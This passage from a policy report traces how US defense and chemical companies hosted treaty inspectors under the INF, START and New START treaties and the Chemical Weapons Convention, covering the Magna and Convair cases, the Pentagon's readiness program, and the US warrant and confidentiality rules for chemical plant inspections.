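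Hercules also depended heavily on government business, so it could complain about the Soviet inspectors but could hardly refuse them. The Magna operation employed 4,000 people, and Olsen said 75 to 80 percent of its work was "missile-oriented." The share of its income that came from Washington may have differed somewhat, but the American government bought the MX and the Trident II, and no other customer could have replaced it.

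Hercules had stopped making motors for the Pershing missile before the treaty covering it was signed, so the government could not have gained that leverage by threatening to cancel Pershing work. If the government used a contract at all, it probably had to use one for another missile or write a new one.

Hercules most likely consented because it could not realistically refuse, and it may have signed a written agreement that remains unpublished. Magna is therefore poor evidence that a company will open a private plant out of goodwill alone. It does show that a reluctant company can become a cooperative host within a few months when its main customer wants it to.

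Alliant Techsystems, another defense contractor, took over the plant before the monitors left, and the arrangement, whatever it was, continued. A government that relies on an informal understanding with a plant's managers would have to reach it again with their successors.

### Daily work at the gate

The first 22 monitors landed in Salt Lake City on July 2, 1988, where journalists and representatives of the governor and the city welcomed them. Their leader, Colonel Anatoly Samarin, toured the fence and exits with his team, then postponed the start of monitoring until July 5 out of respect for Independence Day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

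Samarin told *The New York Times* that his inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals. Some watched the portal and the two exits, and they walked the two miles of fence at random times. The treaty allowed up to 30 monitors, and Lajoie assigned a similar number of Americans to escort them. An agency hosting inspectors on these terms would therefore need about as many escorts as inspectors.

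At first the Soviet inspectors relied mostly on visual observation and measuring tools. Their building arrived by air in late July as four prefabricated modules, along with two small booths for the road exits. American officials examined everything at the airport before it went to the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists account, the building was set on concrete foundations in October, and American escorts installed the wiring and backup generators with the inspectors' help. By mid-October the inspectors were watching the portal from inside the building. Traffic lights, gate switches and closed-circuit television were also installed during the first year.

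In the first weeks, Samarin met daily with Szatkowski and Robert Erickson, the detachment's senior technical manager, to discuss inspection procedures, construction and housing. Some of these matters took more than a year to resolve. Later, the team chiefs met weekly to deal with minor problems, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Larger ones went to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva that the treaty had set up to settle compliance questions.

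Reciprocity made even small decisions harder. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised how Americans were treating their colleagues in Utah. The two American colonels who took turns in command at Votkinsk frequently flew to Magna when they were back in the United States, so that they knew the facts firsthand. The agency coordinated its answers to Soviet questions with other departments and checked them against both the treaty and the treatment of Americans at Votkinsk. Hercules could not make its own deal with the monitors about a parking space or a delivery route, because Soviet officials might repeat any favor or refusal at Votkinsk.

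The December 1989 agreement put many of these arrangements in writing. It covered the number of exits, how the host should present missile stages for inspection, how inspectors should measure them, and the use of radios on fence patrols. The two sides could have settled some of this before the inspectors arrived, but they also needed experience with a working portal to know what to write down.

Relations with the town were good. Before the treaty took effect, a hardware store in Magna put up a sign urging people to arm themselves with a bazooka, and gave Bazooka bubble gum to customers who asked. Once the monitors arrived, clubs, businesses and reporters sent them so many invitations that the agency had to manage them. It passed each invitation to the Soviet team chief, who decided which to accept. The agency then provided transport and escorts. It did not allow visits to private homes.

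### Votkinsk and the Hughes contract

The Soviet state owned the Votkinsk plant, so the government could admit American monitors without a company's consent. One official, Anatoly Tomilov, represented both the plant and the ministry in charge of it at meetings with the Americans. Yet the most serious dispute in the first three years of portal monitoring happened at Votkinsk rather than in Utah.

The dispute concerned CargoScan, an X-ray system the Americans considered essential for telling an SS-20 from an SS-25 inside a closed railcar. In February 1990, after the machine had been installed and tested, Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, operating procedures and storage of the magnetic tapes. On March 1 a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound while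 their governments discussed what to do.

On March 9 the Soviets announced that they would move the car out. The American commander protested, had photographs taken and asked to see inside the missile's canister. The Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left that day without a scan. James Baker, the Secretary of State, protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days working out a solution. The Americans accepted changes that did not reduce what the scanner could do, and it was in use by the end of the month.

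The episode is some evidence against the idea that private ownership is the main obstacle to inspection. The Soviet state owned the Votkinsk plant and had signed the treaty, yet American monitors there waited almost two years for full use of their equipment. Hercules caused no comparable trouble once the Soviet monitors were in place, at least in the period to 1991 that the official history covers. But the Soviets asked for much less in Utah than the Americans did at Votkinsk.

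The United States also used a private company for its own inspections at Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union. As the government set up its inspection agency, Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, who led a Pentagon task force on the treaty, recommended that contractors operate the equipment there. He had been told to keep the agency's staff to a minimum, and he thought contractors were suited to a permanent post. In June 1988 Hughes Technical Services, a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, won the contract. It could fill up to 23 of the 30 American inspector positions, and the agency's own officers and treaty specialists filled the rest.

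Hughes won the contract only after the treaty had taken effect, so it had no staff ready in July. The agency used its own inspection teams instead, rotating them every 15 days for the first six weeks. The first Hughes staff arrived in mid-August, and all 23 were there within a month. They included engineers, electronics technicians, Russian linguists, physician assistants and cooks.

Hughes employees counted as inspectors under the treaty, whatever their job. Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse from 1991, wrote in a letter that everyone worked several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building, monitoring traffic from the plant. Officers from the agency stayed in command and handled communication with Soviet officials.

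Hatch had complained that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents while the Americans would be hired technicians. Jerry Porter, who led the Hughes team, partly confirmed this. He had more than 300 résumés to choose from and said he could have found better technicians, but he preferred patient and personable people because the conditions would be hard. This was probably the right choice for a job that consisted largely of watching a gate with the same colleagues for weeks, provided that the government's own specialists assessed anything suspicious.

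Those conditions were much worse than in Utah, although reciprocity ensured that both sides had similar rights. Sanders described 30 people confined to about two and a half acres. They had to request permission a day ahead to leave, and she wrote that their hosts refused about as often as they agreed. The Soviets in Utah lived in a suburb, and over the years the Americans let them travel farther, eventually to national parks across the state with an escort.

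### Who paid

The monitors first stayed in an apartment complex in Salt Lake City. The Americans offered two options for permanent housing, and the Soviets picked a five-acre site in West Jordan, about eight miles southeast of the plant. The American government proposed a $1.6 million complex with a clubhouse, swimming pool, spa and tennis court. The Americans built it, and Moscow had to pay for it. Construction began in October 1988, and the monitors moved in on April 18, 1989.

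Sources disagree about the Hughes contract. The official history gives its value as $1.8 million. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union* reported $1.6 million for the first two months and up to $24.1 million if the Air Force extended it for five years, with 25 employees rather than 23. The difference between the totals would be easier to explain if the history counted only an initial period. The larger figure averages about $4.8 million a year over five years, for most of the staff at one post.

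The full cost of hosting the Soviets at Magna is harder to establish. GAO found that agencies did not always record their treaty costs separately, and that the available figures left out the salaries of full-time military personnel and some civilians. The American government built the portal road and paid for work in the inspection area. It is uncertain who paid for the fence, or whether anyone compensated Hercules for its employees' time or for delays to its shipments.

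GAO also concluded that an agency should identify and hire its inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and that it needs enough money to begin preparing before ratification. At Magna, the treaty took effect on June 1 and monitoring could start 30 days later, which would have been far too little time to build a fence and train a workforce. Legislators may still dislike paying to implement a treaty they have not yet approved.

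### The monitors leave

Russia kept monitors at the gate until the last days of May 2001. A new group arrived as late as May 4, although officials expected visiting dignitaries to replace many of them before the end. The Russians were scheduled to lower their flag at the plant on May 28, sign a final monthly report and fly home two days later.

Amy Fielding, a spokeswoman for the American detachment, told the *Deseret News* that relations had become more cooperative but the monitors' job had not changed. They still checked that no Pershing motors left the plant, which had stopped making them in 1987. *Russian Inspection Station* reports that the monitors' building and booths went into storage in Wendover, Utah, with their Russian furniture and monitoring equipment still inside.

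## Preparing contractors for short visits under the INF, START and New START treaties

Hercules held its first planning meeting with Soviet officials more than four months before the monitors arrived. A contractor on the list for short-notice inspections could start preparing just as early, but it had only a few hours' warning of each visit, and the inspectors came inside the plant.

General Dynamics was one of the first companies to prepare for these visits. Its Convair division had made launch vehicles for ground-launched cruise missiles at Plant 19, a 1.6-million-square-foot complex beside San Diego's airport. The INF Treaty banned the missiles and their launchers and let Soviet teams return until 2001 to check that Convair had not started making them again.

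### The first visit to Convair

George Roos, the division's vice president for human resources, wrote the plan for hosting the inspectors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*, he also began learning Russian, took a course on the treaty in Washington, and sent several key employees to a course on Soviet affairs. Roos feared that a single diplomatic incident would leave everyone involved "in the soup". He wanted each inspection to be a "non-event", and thought treating the Soviets as distinguished guests was the best way to achieve this.

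The Defense Department called the company at 3:30 a.m. on Sunday, July 3, 1988, to give four hours' notice. Roos reached his office shortly after five, and the ten Soviet inspectors landed next door at 6:30. Their leader spoke no English and the American officer who met him spoke no Russian, so Roos greeted him with the little he had learned. A Defense Department translator then took over. After a one-hour briefing, the inspectors went through the plant with tape measures, clipboards and scales.

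In the hours before each visit, Convair opened a small camp in one of the plant's parking lots, with half a dozen trailers for sleeping and meetings and a large tent where a company cook served up to four meals a day. An inspection involved about 100 people, including the Soviets, American officials and Convair staff. The teams usually worked until 11 p.m. and started again at 4 a.m., and a visit could last more than 32 hours. The Defense Department reimbursed Convair afterwards.

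By March 1990 Soviet teams had returned twice. The first visit fell on a holiday weekend, when few employees were at work, but production continued during the other two. Convair could not predict how often they would come, because the treaty set only a national quota. The Soviet Union could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, and it could choose any site on the list.

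### What the inspectors could see

Plant 19 also housed General Dynamics' Space Systems division and several Defense Department agencies, so the inspectors walked past a lot of work unrelated to the treaty. An Air Force spokesman told the press that the inspectors had "the run of the place". They could open doors and look into any container large enough to hold part of the banned system.

Tarps covered the top-secret projects. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Snap-Check Defense Plant*, the inspectors could lift a tarp just long enough to check that it was not hiding a launcher or another key component. This is a simple form of managed access, which means negotiating limits on what inspectors may see while still letting them check compliance. It suited Convair because a missile launcher is a large vehicle that an expert can recognize at a glance, without time to learn much about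 anything else. The Soviets could still tell that something secret was under a tarp and roughly how big it was.

The company could also refuse to open a box. If it did, an American took two photographs of the box with the Soviets' instant camera, and the pictures went into the final report. Refusing kept the contents secret, but the report then contained a question the US government had not answered.

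### How a short visit can go wrong

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, American officials disagreed about which of Convair's buildings the Soviets could inspect. Senator Pete Wilson of California wrote to President Reagan about the problem two weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State, Defense Depts. Differ on Soviet Plant Inspections*. The State Department had told Wilson that inspectors could enter only Building 3, where Convair made the launchers. Senior Defense Department officials who had worked on the negotiations thought the treaty also covered Buildings 1 and 2.

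General Dynamics hoped to use those two buildings to make rail launchers for the MX, a long-range missile that the treaty did not cover. Wilson argued that the Air Force could not give the company that work if the Soviets could enter the buildings. The company therefore risked losing a major contract before any inspector arrived, and it had no power to decide whether the buildings would be open to inspection.

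It is unclear which department's interpretation prevailed. The Air Force spokesman's remark suggests that the inspectors had wide access. But the official history (Federation of American Scientists copy) includes a photograph of a plant escort drawing the "inspectable area" for them, so there was some boundary. The two governments could have avoided this uncertainty by agreeing on a plan of each site before signing.

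The dispute also shows why a host has to consider secret work next to the inspected area. At Magna, the worry was that resident monitors might pick up communications around the plant. The United States reportedly spent about $100 million to make those communications more secure, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). Inspectors on a short visit have much less time to eavesdrop, but they may walk past a neighboring project.

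Staff at an unprepared site may reveal too much or block something that the inspectors have a right to see. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* describes a rehearsal at Redstone Arsenal, an Army depot in Alabama, at which a Soviet reporter asked where the nuclear warheads were. Colonel Thomas Brown, who managed the Pershing missile program, replied that the treaty did not cover warheads. "You're not entitled to see them, and I'm not obliged to discuss them," he said. Few factory workers could answer so precisely without training.

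Martin Marietta prepared for this risk at its plant in Middle River, Maryland, which had made launchers for an older Pershing missile. Managers held mock inspections for months before a Soviet team arrived on August 4, 1988, and briefed more than 4,000 employees on security and the treaty. Briefing so many employees makes sense because inspectors can walk up to almost anyone's workplace.

### Who owned the plants

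General Dynamics probably did not own Plant 19, which weakens Convair as evidence about private property. An Army Corps of Engineers history, reproduced in the California State Military Museum's *Historic California Posts, Camps, Stations and Airfields*, states that the Air Force took the property by condemnation in 1953. General Dynamics then operated it for the government.

The same web page also gives figures that contradict this history, putting the plant at 2,850 acres and the government's share at only 2 percent of the land and a quarter of the floor space. The Corps' version is more credible because it relies on county records, which show a site of about 78 acres. NAVFAC, the Navy's engineering command, lists the base that now occupies the site at a similar size, about 60 acres. The 2,850-acre figure may include land that General Dynamics owned elsewhere.

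If the Corps is right that the government owned Plant 19, it could admit the Soviets as the owner, but it needed General Dynamics for the guides, the meals and the knowledge of what lay under each tarp. The official history's account of the Middle River visit does not identify that plant's owner. The INF visits are good evidence of how a contractor can prepare, but they do not show that a company will open its own property to inspectors.

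### The Pentagon's readiness program

The companies on the INF list knew that inspectors might come. By 1990 many others had reason to worry, because American and Soviet negotiators were discussing "suspect-site" inspections for the START treaty. The Congressional Budget Office expected these inspections to take place at undeclared sites and assumed there would be 10 to 20 a year in each country. It noted that a government might send inspectors without any particular suspicion, to keep the other side from working out what its own spies knew.

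The Defense Department set up a program that year to help defense facilities prepare for treaty inspections. An abstract titled *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999) lists the program's services as workshops, specialized training, security assessments and direct help to staff at the sites. Its members included the CIA, the FBI, the Energy and Commerce Departments, and military agencies. This mix suggests that the program served counterintelligence as much as compliance.

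Preparation starts with a survey of the site to find every object and room large enough to fall under the treaty's size rules, because inspectors may ask to see them. Managers then decide which of these would reveal an unrelated secret, and whether to cover them, move them or keep the inspectors' route away from them. Shrouds need to be ready in advance. The Congressional Budget Office thought a host might get about 24 hours' notice before inspectors arrived at a suspect site, which would allow some covering. But the host might also have to restrict traffic in and out of the building during that time, so that inspectors could trust that nothing important had left.

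A mock inspection then tests the plan and gets people used to outsiders. Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency said the idea of even the American Army and Air Force visiting a submarine facility had been "anathema" until the government began holding rehearsals.

Covering things would not be enough at some sites. The Congressional Budget Office expected that a country might refuse a suspect-site inspection to protect industrial secrets, to avoid the cost of shutting down production, or because of the Fourth Amendment. The country would then probably have to satisfy the other side in another way, which might mean that a factory had to release detailed records of its output and raw materials. Some companies would find this worse than the visit, since a competitor can learn more from such records than from a walk through the building.

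Contractors could choose whether to use the program, at least under its later rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) offers contractors the program's advice and support "on an as-requested basis". It also requires Pentagon organizations involved in arms control to make sure that their facilities and programs have security plans that take the treaties into account, so the office paying for a contractor's work could still want a plan even if the contractor declined the help.

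When the advisers contact a plant, the 2009 rules also require them to coordinate with every Pentagon organization that has a contract there. This matters at a site like Plant 19, where one customer may know nothing about another's secret project. The program had its own budget for this work. Companies outside the defense industry could also ask for help, but they needed the Pentagon's approval and might have to pay. An AI developer with no defense contracts would have been in this group.

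### What the visits were expected to cost

In September 1990 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that START would cost the United States between $410 million and $1.83 billion in one-time expenses, and then $100 million to $390 million a year. Including four other agreements then awaiting completion or approval raised the estimate to between $600 million and $3.0 billion in one-time expenses, plus $200 million to $700 million a year. All figures are in 1990 dollars. These totals are a poor guide to the cost of hosting inspectors, because more than half of the one-time START estimate was for destroying American weapons.

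The estimates for individual sites are more useful to a company. Plans and shrouds for a suspect-site inspection would cost between $50,000 and $250,000. Disruption at a factory would cost between $100,000 and $5 million, apparently for each visit. The study's highest estimate for suspect-site inspections in the United States was $100 million a year, which equals 20 visits at $5 million each. If these figures are roughly right, lost production is a much bigger concern for a company than the cost of preparing. Convair's production lines kept running, which is encouraging.

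In its estimate of disruption costs, the Congressional Budget Office assumed that the government would compensate private owners for lost output, but this assumption did not guarantee any company payment. The Defense Department did reimburse General Dynamics, though the Los Angeles Times account does not specify whether the money covered anything beyond the direct costs of hosting.

### START I at contractor plants

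The final START treaty exposed far fewer companies than the Congressional Budget Office had expected. It listed only three sites in the United States as open to suspect-site inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States*. Two were contractors' plants, one run by Aerojet in Sacramento, California, and the other by Hercules in Magna, Utah. The third was Hill Air Force Base, also in Utah. Inspectors were to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile long-range missiles or their first stages at these sites.

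Despite the name, these were short-notice inspections of sites on an agreed list, and the other side did not have to allege a breach. The same document also mentions in passing inspections at undeclared sites, so other companies may have been open to inspection too.

START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required the inspecting country to announce a team at least 16 hours before it landed and to name the site between 4 and 24 hours after it arrived. Aerojet could therefore learn that a team was on its way to the United States without knowing whether it was coming to Sacramento. A team could also go from one site to the next without returning to its point of entry. Size was important, as it had been under the INF Treaty, and the State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* applied size criteria to containers, vehicles, buildings and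 objects under covers.

START protected contractors less than the INF Treaty had in one respect. The INF Treaty had let the United States reject any inspector without giving a reason. Under START, it could reject an inspector for short visits only if he was under indictment in the United States or if it had convicted or expelled him, though it could still reject resident monitors whom it found unacceptable. A company on the suspect-site list therefore had to assume that some visitors might be intelligence officers, and rely on its covers and escorts.

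Moscow never used its right under START to post up to 30 resident monitors at Thiokol's Peacekeeper plant in Promontory. The right lapsed in 2001, a year after the United States notified Russia that it had stopped producing the missile, according to DTRA.

Thiokol could not ignore the possibility in the meantime, because Russia had to give only 30 days' notice before sending people to survey the plant for a monitoring post. It had to give another 30 days' notice before the monitors arrived, which is enough time to brief employees but not to build much. If the monitors had come, they could not have X-rayed missiles under START, although the INF Treaty had allowed it.

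The cost may have deterred Moscow. The Congressional Budget Office had already noted that the Soviets seemed to prefer to save money on INF inspections, for example by using commercial flights. The office's START estimate assumed resident monitors at four or five American sites, which would cost the United States $55 million to $135 million a year. At Promontory, the only spending needed was whatever the government and Thiokol spent on preparation.

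### Why New START says little about private firms

New START's 18 annual visits were to sites with strategic weapons and served mainly to check each side's count of missiles, bombers and warheads. *The last levee* (Conrad, 2021) describes inspectors taking inventory of weapons for long-range missiles, submarines and bombers, and mentions no visit to a company's plant. The treaty is therefore poor evidence of whether private owners will admit inspectors.

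Production plants became less important partly because the original fear had faded. Linton Brooks, who negotiated START I for the United States, recalled that the Americans had monitored Votkinsk because they worried that Moscow could bring together large numbers of spare missiles and launchers, which he said "has proven not to be a genuine worry." Under New START, Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before new solid-fueled missiles left a plant, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States could then look for those missiles elsewhere, using satellites and later inspections.

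According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kenneth Myers, who directed DTRA when the treaty took effect, gave reporters three further reasons for having fewer inspections: American inspectors now knew the Russian systems well, there were fewer weapons to check, and the two countries had merged several kinds of inspection into one. There was also less reason to watch American factories, since Peacekeeper production had ended a decade earlier.

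Contractors still had work to do under New START, and the government wrote some of it into at least one contract. In December 2010, two months before the treaty took effect, John Liang (2010) of the trade publication Inside Defense published language from a contract for missile-defense interceptors at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The contract required the company to plan for two exhibitions, at which it would open five interceptor silos to show what they contained. The first was due within three years of the treaty's start and the second during the rest of its ten-year term. The company also had to plan a mock inspection before each exhibition.

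These terms made treaty support an ordinary contract task with its own line items, so the company could include it in its price. The government could also insist on rehearsals, which the readiness program only offered. But the silos were on an Air Force base, and the company agreed to help there rather than open its own property. A similar clause for a company-owned plant would also need a right of entry.

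Hosts also kept preparing for visits after inspections halted in 2020. DTRA's inspectors were still holding regular exercises in October 2021, but neither side inspected the other again before New START expired, almost six years after the halt. By then, staff at an American site could have gone through several rounds of training without meeting a Russian inspector.

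## Writing a statute for commercial sites: chemical weapons inspections in the United States

The Pentagon could write treaty duties into the Vandenberg contract because the company was already working for it. Many companies that the CWC covers make ordinary industrial chemicals and have no defense contract, so the government has little leverage over them as a customer. In October 1998 Congress therefore passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which applies to any company that handles enough of the chemicals the treaty covers.

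The law came after the treaty had taken effect in April 1997. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first rules in December 1999, according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). Inspectors first visited an American chemical company in May 2000, so the United States belonged to the treaty for three years before it hosted any industrial inspections.

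### What a company declares

A company's duties begin with paperwork. The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts but that can also be used to make those weapons. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry often makes in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. A fourth, much broader category covers most other carbon compounds. Inspectors visit plants that make these because the same equipment might also make more dangerous chemicals.

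About 725 American businesses must report under the system, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance* (2025), a summary of a Commerce Department notice. Many will never be inspected. A Schedule 2 plant, for example, can be inspected only if it handles ten times the amount that requires a declaration.

The bureau's current rules, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, set different terms for each type of site:

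| Type of site | Open to inspection above | Minimum notice to the US government | Longest routine visit | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | 24 hours before the team lands (72 for a first visit) | Fixed in the facility agreement | Set by the OPCW according to risk |
| Schedule 2 | 10 metric tons of most chemicals, less for the most toxic | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | 2 per site |
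| Schedule 3 | 200 metric tons | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | 2 per site, and 20 nationwide together with the sites below |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 metric tons | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | 2 per site, within the same 20 |

The OPCW chooses which sites to inspect. For Schedule 3 and the other organic chemicals, it selects sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. For Schedule 2, it considers how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores, and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons. These procedures provide the neutral criteria that American courts expect before they grant an administrative warrant.

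### Notice and consent

When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the State Department must send written notice to the plant's owner and operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice must explain how the OPCW selected the site, when the inspection will start and end, and who the inspectors are. The Bureau of Industry and Security separately asks the company whether it consents to the inspection and offers an advance team to help it prepare. The team usually reaches the area within one or two days of the OPCW's announcement, at no cost to the company.

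Under section 6725 of the U.S. Code, the owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". But an owner who consents gives up a lot of control. Under the bureau's rules, consent covers any area, object, interview or record that the inspectors need to complete their task, apart from defense technology under export control. If the plant's manager thinks a request goes too far, the leader of the American escort team decides whether it is reasonable. A chemical company that has consented can argue its case to the escorts, but it has no veto like the one at Convair, where the company could decline to open a particular box.

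### What happens if a plant refuses

Suppose a plant in Ohio made 300 metric tons of triethanolamine last year. This Schedule 3 chemical is used in detergents and cosmetics, and the amount is above the 200-ton threshold. At 9 a.m. on a Wednesday, the OPCW tells the State Department that a team will reach the plant at 9 a.m. on Monday, the shortest notice the rules allow. The State Department's letter arrives by 3 p.m., along with the bureau's request for consent.

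The owner has four hours to agree. If he has not agreed by 7 p.m., the bureau will seek an administrative warrant. It will have about 110 hours left to get it, though these include a weekend. The same process would leave about 38 hours at a Schedule 2 plant, and at a Schedule 1 plant it could leave as few as 14 before the team landed in the United States. A government that wants shorter notice in a future treaty would therefore need a judge on call to issue warrants.

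The government's sworn statement to the judge must show that:

- the treaty is in force for the United States;
- the plant has to file declarations and is open to routine inspection;
- the purpose is one that the law sets for this type of site, which at a Schedule 3 plant means checking that its activities match its declarations;
- the search will cover specific items, documents and areas;
- the plant has had no more than one routine inspection so far that year, and the visit will not take the national total for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites above 20;
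- the OPCW selected the plant by the treaty's procedures;
- the inspection will fall between a stated earliest start and latest finish; and
- it will not exceed the treaty's time limit unless the company agrees.

The limit of one earlier visit does not apply to Schedule 1 plants. The government must instead show that inspections of these plants are no more frequent or intensive than the risk justifies.

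If the statement is complete, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant, so the judge has little room to decide whether the inspection is a good idea. The owner normally can't object before the warrant is issued, because the judge hears only the government unless the government asks otherwise.

An owner who still refuses entry when the escorts arrive with a warrant risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. He can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and appeal the result to a federal court. A person who knowingly breaks the rule can also go to prison for up to a year, and a district court can order the company to comply.

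The daily penalty alone might not make a large company comply. If an inspection would disrupt a chemical plant as badly as in the Congressional Budget Office's highest estimate for START, the plant's managers might prefer to pay the fine. The court order and the threat of prison probably matter more.

### How refusal can be both lawful and unlawful

Section 6726 of the Code makes it unlawful to willfully refuse "entry or inspection" that the Act authorizes, which seems to contradict the owner's right to refuse for no reason. The two sections are consistent if an inspection becomes authorized only when the owner consents or a judge issues a warrant. On this reading, the Ohio owner acted lawfully on Wednesday evening but broke the law on Monday morning.

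The bureau's rules make the wording slightly awkward because they call the State Department's first letter an "inspection authorization". If that letter were enough to make refusal a crime, owners would have no real right to withhold consent. Congress is unlikely to have meant this, and such a rule would also be hard to defend in court after *Patel*, the case about hotel registers. Congress probably intended a judge to review the inspection before the owner faces any penalty for blocking it.

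An owner gains little by refusing an inspection. The warrant gives the company a written limit on what inspectors may search, but they get roughly the same access as they would with consent. Refusal mainly makes the government go through a judge, and the company loses some goodwill with the escorts, whom it relies on to resist excessive requests.

### Why the government could not simply use contracts

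Congress ruled out the easiest alternative to this procedure. Section 6712 of the U.S. Code forbids the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right for the treaty's purposes in return for a federal contract or any other federal benefit, and 41 U.S.C. 2309 repeats the ban in the law on government purchasing. The Pentagon therefore cannot require a chemical supplier to promise in its contract to admit OPCW inspectors without a warrant.

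Under the second section's one exception, an agency may still include a clause that lets it inspect whether the contractor is performing the contract properly. For example, a Pentagon official can check the quality of solvent that the Army has ordered, but the agency could not use the same clause to bring in an international team to check a declaration.

Neither section explains why Congress wanted the ban. Congress most likely wanted to stop the government from avoiding its new warrant procedure through a contract clause of the kind Stockton had recommended. One clue is that the contractor section originally referred to an implementing act "of 1997", a mistake that Congress corrected when it reorganized the purchasing laws in 2011. The wrong year suggests that the wording came from an earlier draft, written when critics were attacking the treaty over searches without warrants.

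The phrase "any benefit" probably covers licenses as well as contracts. If so, the government cannot require a company to give up its right to demand a warrant in exchange for a license to make a dangerous chemical. The ban applies only to waivers of constitutional rights, so a contract could presumably still require a supplier to train its staff, rehearse an inspection and cooperate once a judge had issued a warrant.

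Both sections apply only to the CWC. They do not prevent the government from putting an inspection clause into a contract with a missile manufacturer or an AI developer under some future agreement, although the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions would still limit what it could demand. But Congress could add a similar ban when it implements another treaty, as it did with the CWC, and an administration that planned to rely on contracts would have to persuade Congress not to.

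### Inside the plant

Escorts from the Commerce Department accompany the inspectors, and the law requires at least one FBI agent to be present. In 1999 Congress provided for the State Department to reimburse the FBI for up to $2 million of its costs over the next two years. The law also bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from the escort team. Without that rule, managers would have had good reason to fear that a chemical weapons inspection would lead to fines for unrelated environmental or safety violations.

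The company opens the inspection with a briefing of up to three hours on the site's layout, processes and safety rules. In its guidance for companies, the bureau calls this briefing critical to a cooperative atmosphere. The inspectors then tour the declared plant, which can include storage tanks, reaction vessels, laboratories, waste areas and the first aid room. They may look at other parts of the site if something they have seen is unclear. They can also interview employees, take photographs and ask for samples.

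The company must also show inspectors the documents behind its declarations since the start of the previous calendar year, including records of how the declared chemicals moved into, around and out of the site. If an earlier owner kept some of those records, that owner must produce them. At Magna, the government had to rely on a new company to continue whatever understanding Hercules had reached. The statute avoids that problem because it binds whoever owns the plant.

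Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the escorts and the company. The company later gets at least seven working days to comment on the OPCW's final report. The bureau then sends a letter about anything the company needs to fix, such as an inaccurate declaration. Within 90 days, the company must also report what the inspection cost it, ideally with separate figures for staff, records and lost production.

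### Facility agreements

A facility agreement between the United States and the OPCW removes much of the uncertainty about a visit by setting out how inspectors will examine a particular plant. It lists the areas, equipment, computers, records and samples that they may and may not inspect. Convair would have benefited from a similar agreement before senators and officials began arguing over which of its buildings the Soviets could enter.

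Schedule 1 sites must have an agreement. A Schedule 2 site gets one unless the company and the OPCW both consider it unnecessary. The inspectors and escorts usually draft the Schedule 2 agreement during the first visit. At other sites, the government seeks an agreement only if the company asks.

The company does not sign the agreement, but it can help the government prepare for the talks, observe them as far as the treaty allows, and comment on the text before it becomes final. The Bureau of Industry and Security has to consider those comments but can reject them. A company with unusual secrets still has good reason to request an agreement, because limits can then be negotiated before inspectors arrive. A company with an agreement keeps its right to refuse a particular inspection.

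### Protecting the company's secrets

Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not examine a company's financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, its sales and marketing data other than shipment records, or the records it keeps to comply with environmental and workplace safety laws. A company's research is therefore protected only as long as inspectors can do their job without it. At most chemical plants they can, because they can answer the main questions from production and shipment records. This would be much less true at an AI developer if a treaty limited the research itself.

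Samples need separate rules because a chemist can work out a company's formula from a small amount of its product. The company decides who takes the sample, and the law forbids sending it to a laboratory outside the United States. Analysts may use it only to check for listed chemicals that the company has not declared, unless the government first consults the company and then agrees to another use.

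The president can also keep particular inspectors out, and no court can review his decision. In deciding whether to object to someone, he must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has been involved in terrorism, has committed what would be a felony in the United States, or would threaten the country's security or "economic well-being". These grounds are much broader than those START allowed for short visits, and the economic one seems aimed at industrial spies.

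Some of the information goes into government files, where a competitor might try to obtain it with a public records request. Section 6744 of the U.S. Code exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act. The definition includes trade secrets, chemical structures, plant designs and operating methods. Officials can still share the information with the OPCW, other treaty members and committees of Congress, and can use it to enforce the law. They can also publish it if they decide this is in the national interest, but they must usually give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing if it objects. A federal employee who knowingly leaks protected information can go to prison for up to five years.

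The law applies the same rules to OPCW employees, but an American court would struggle to punish an inspector who had gone home. So Congress also let companies claim money from the US government.

### Who pays for a leaked secret

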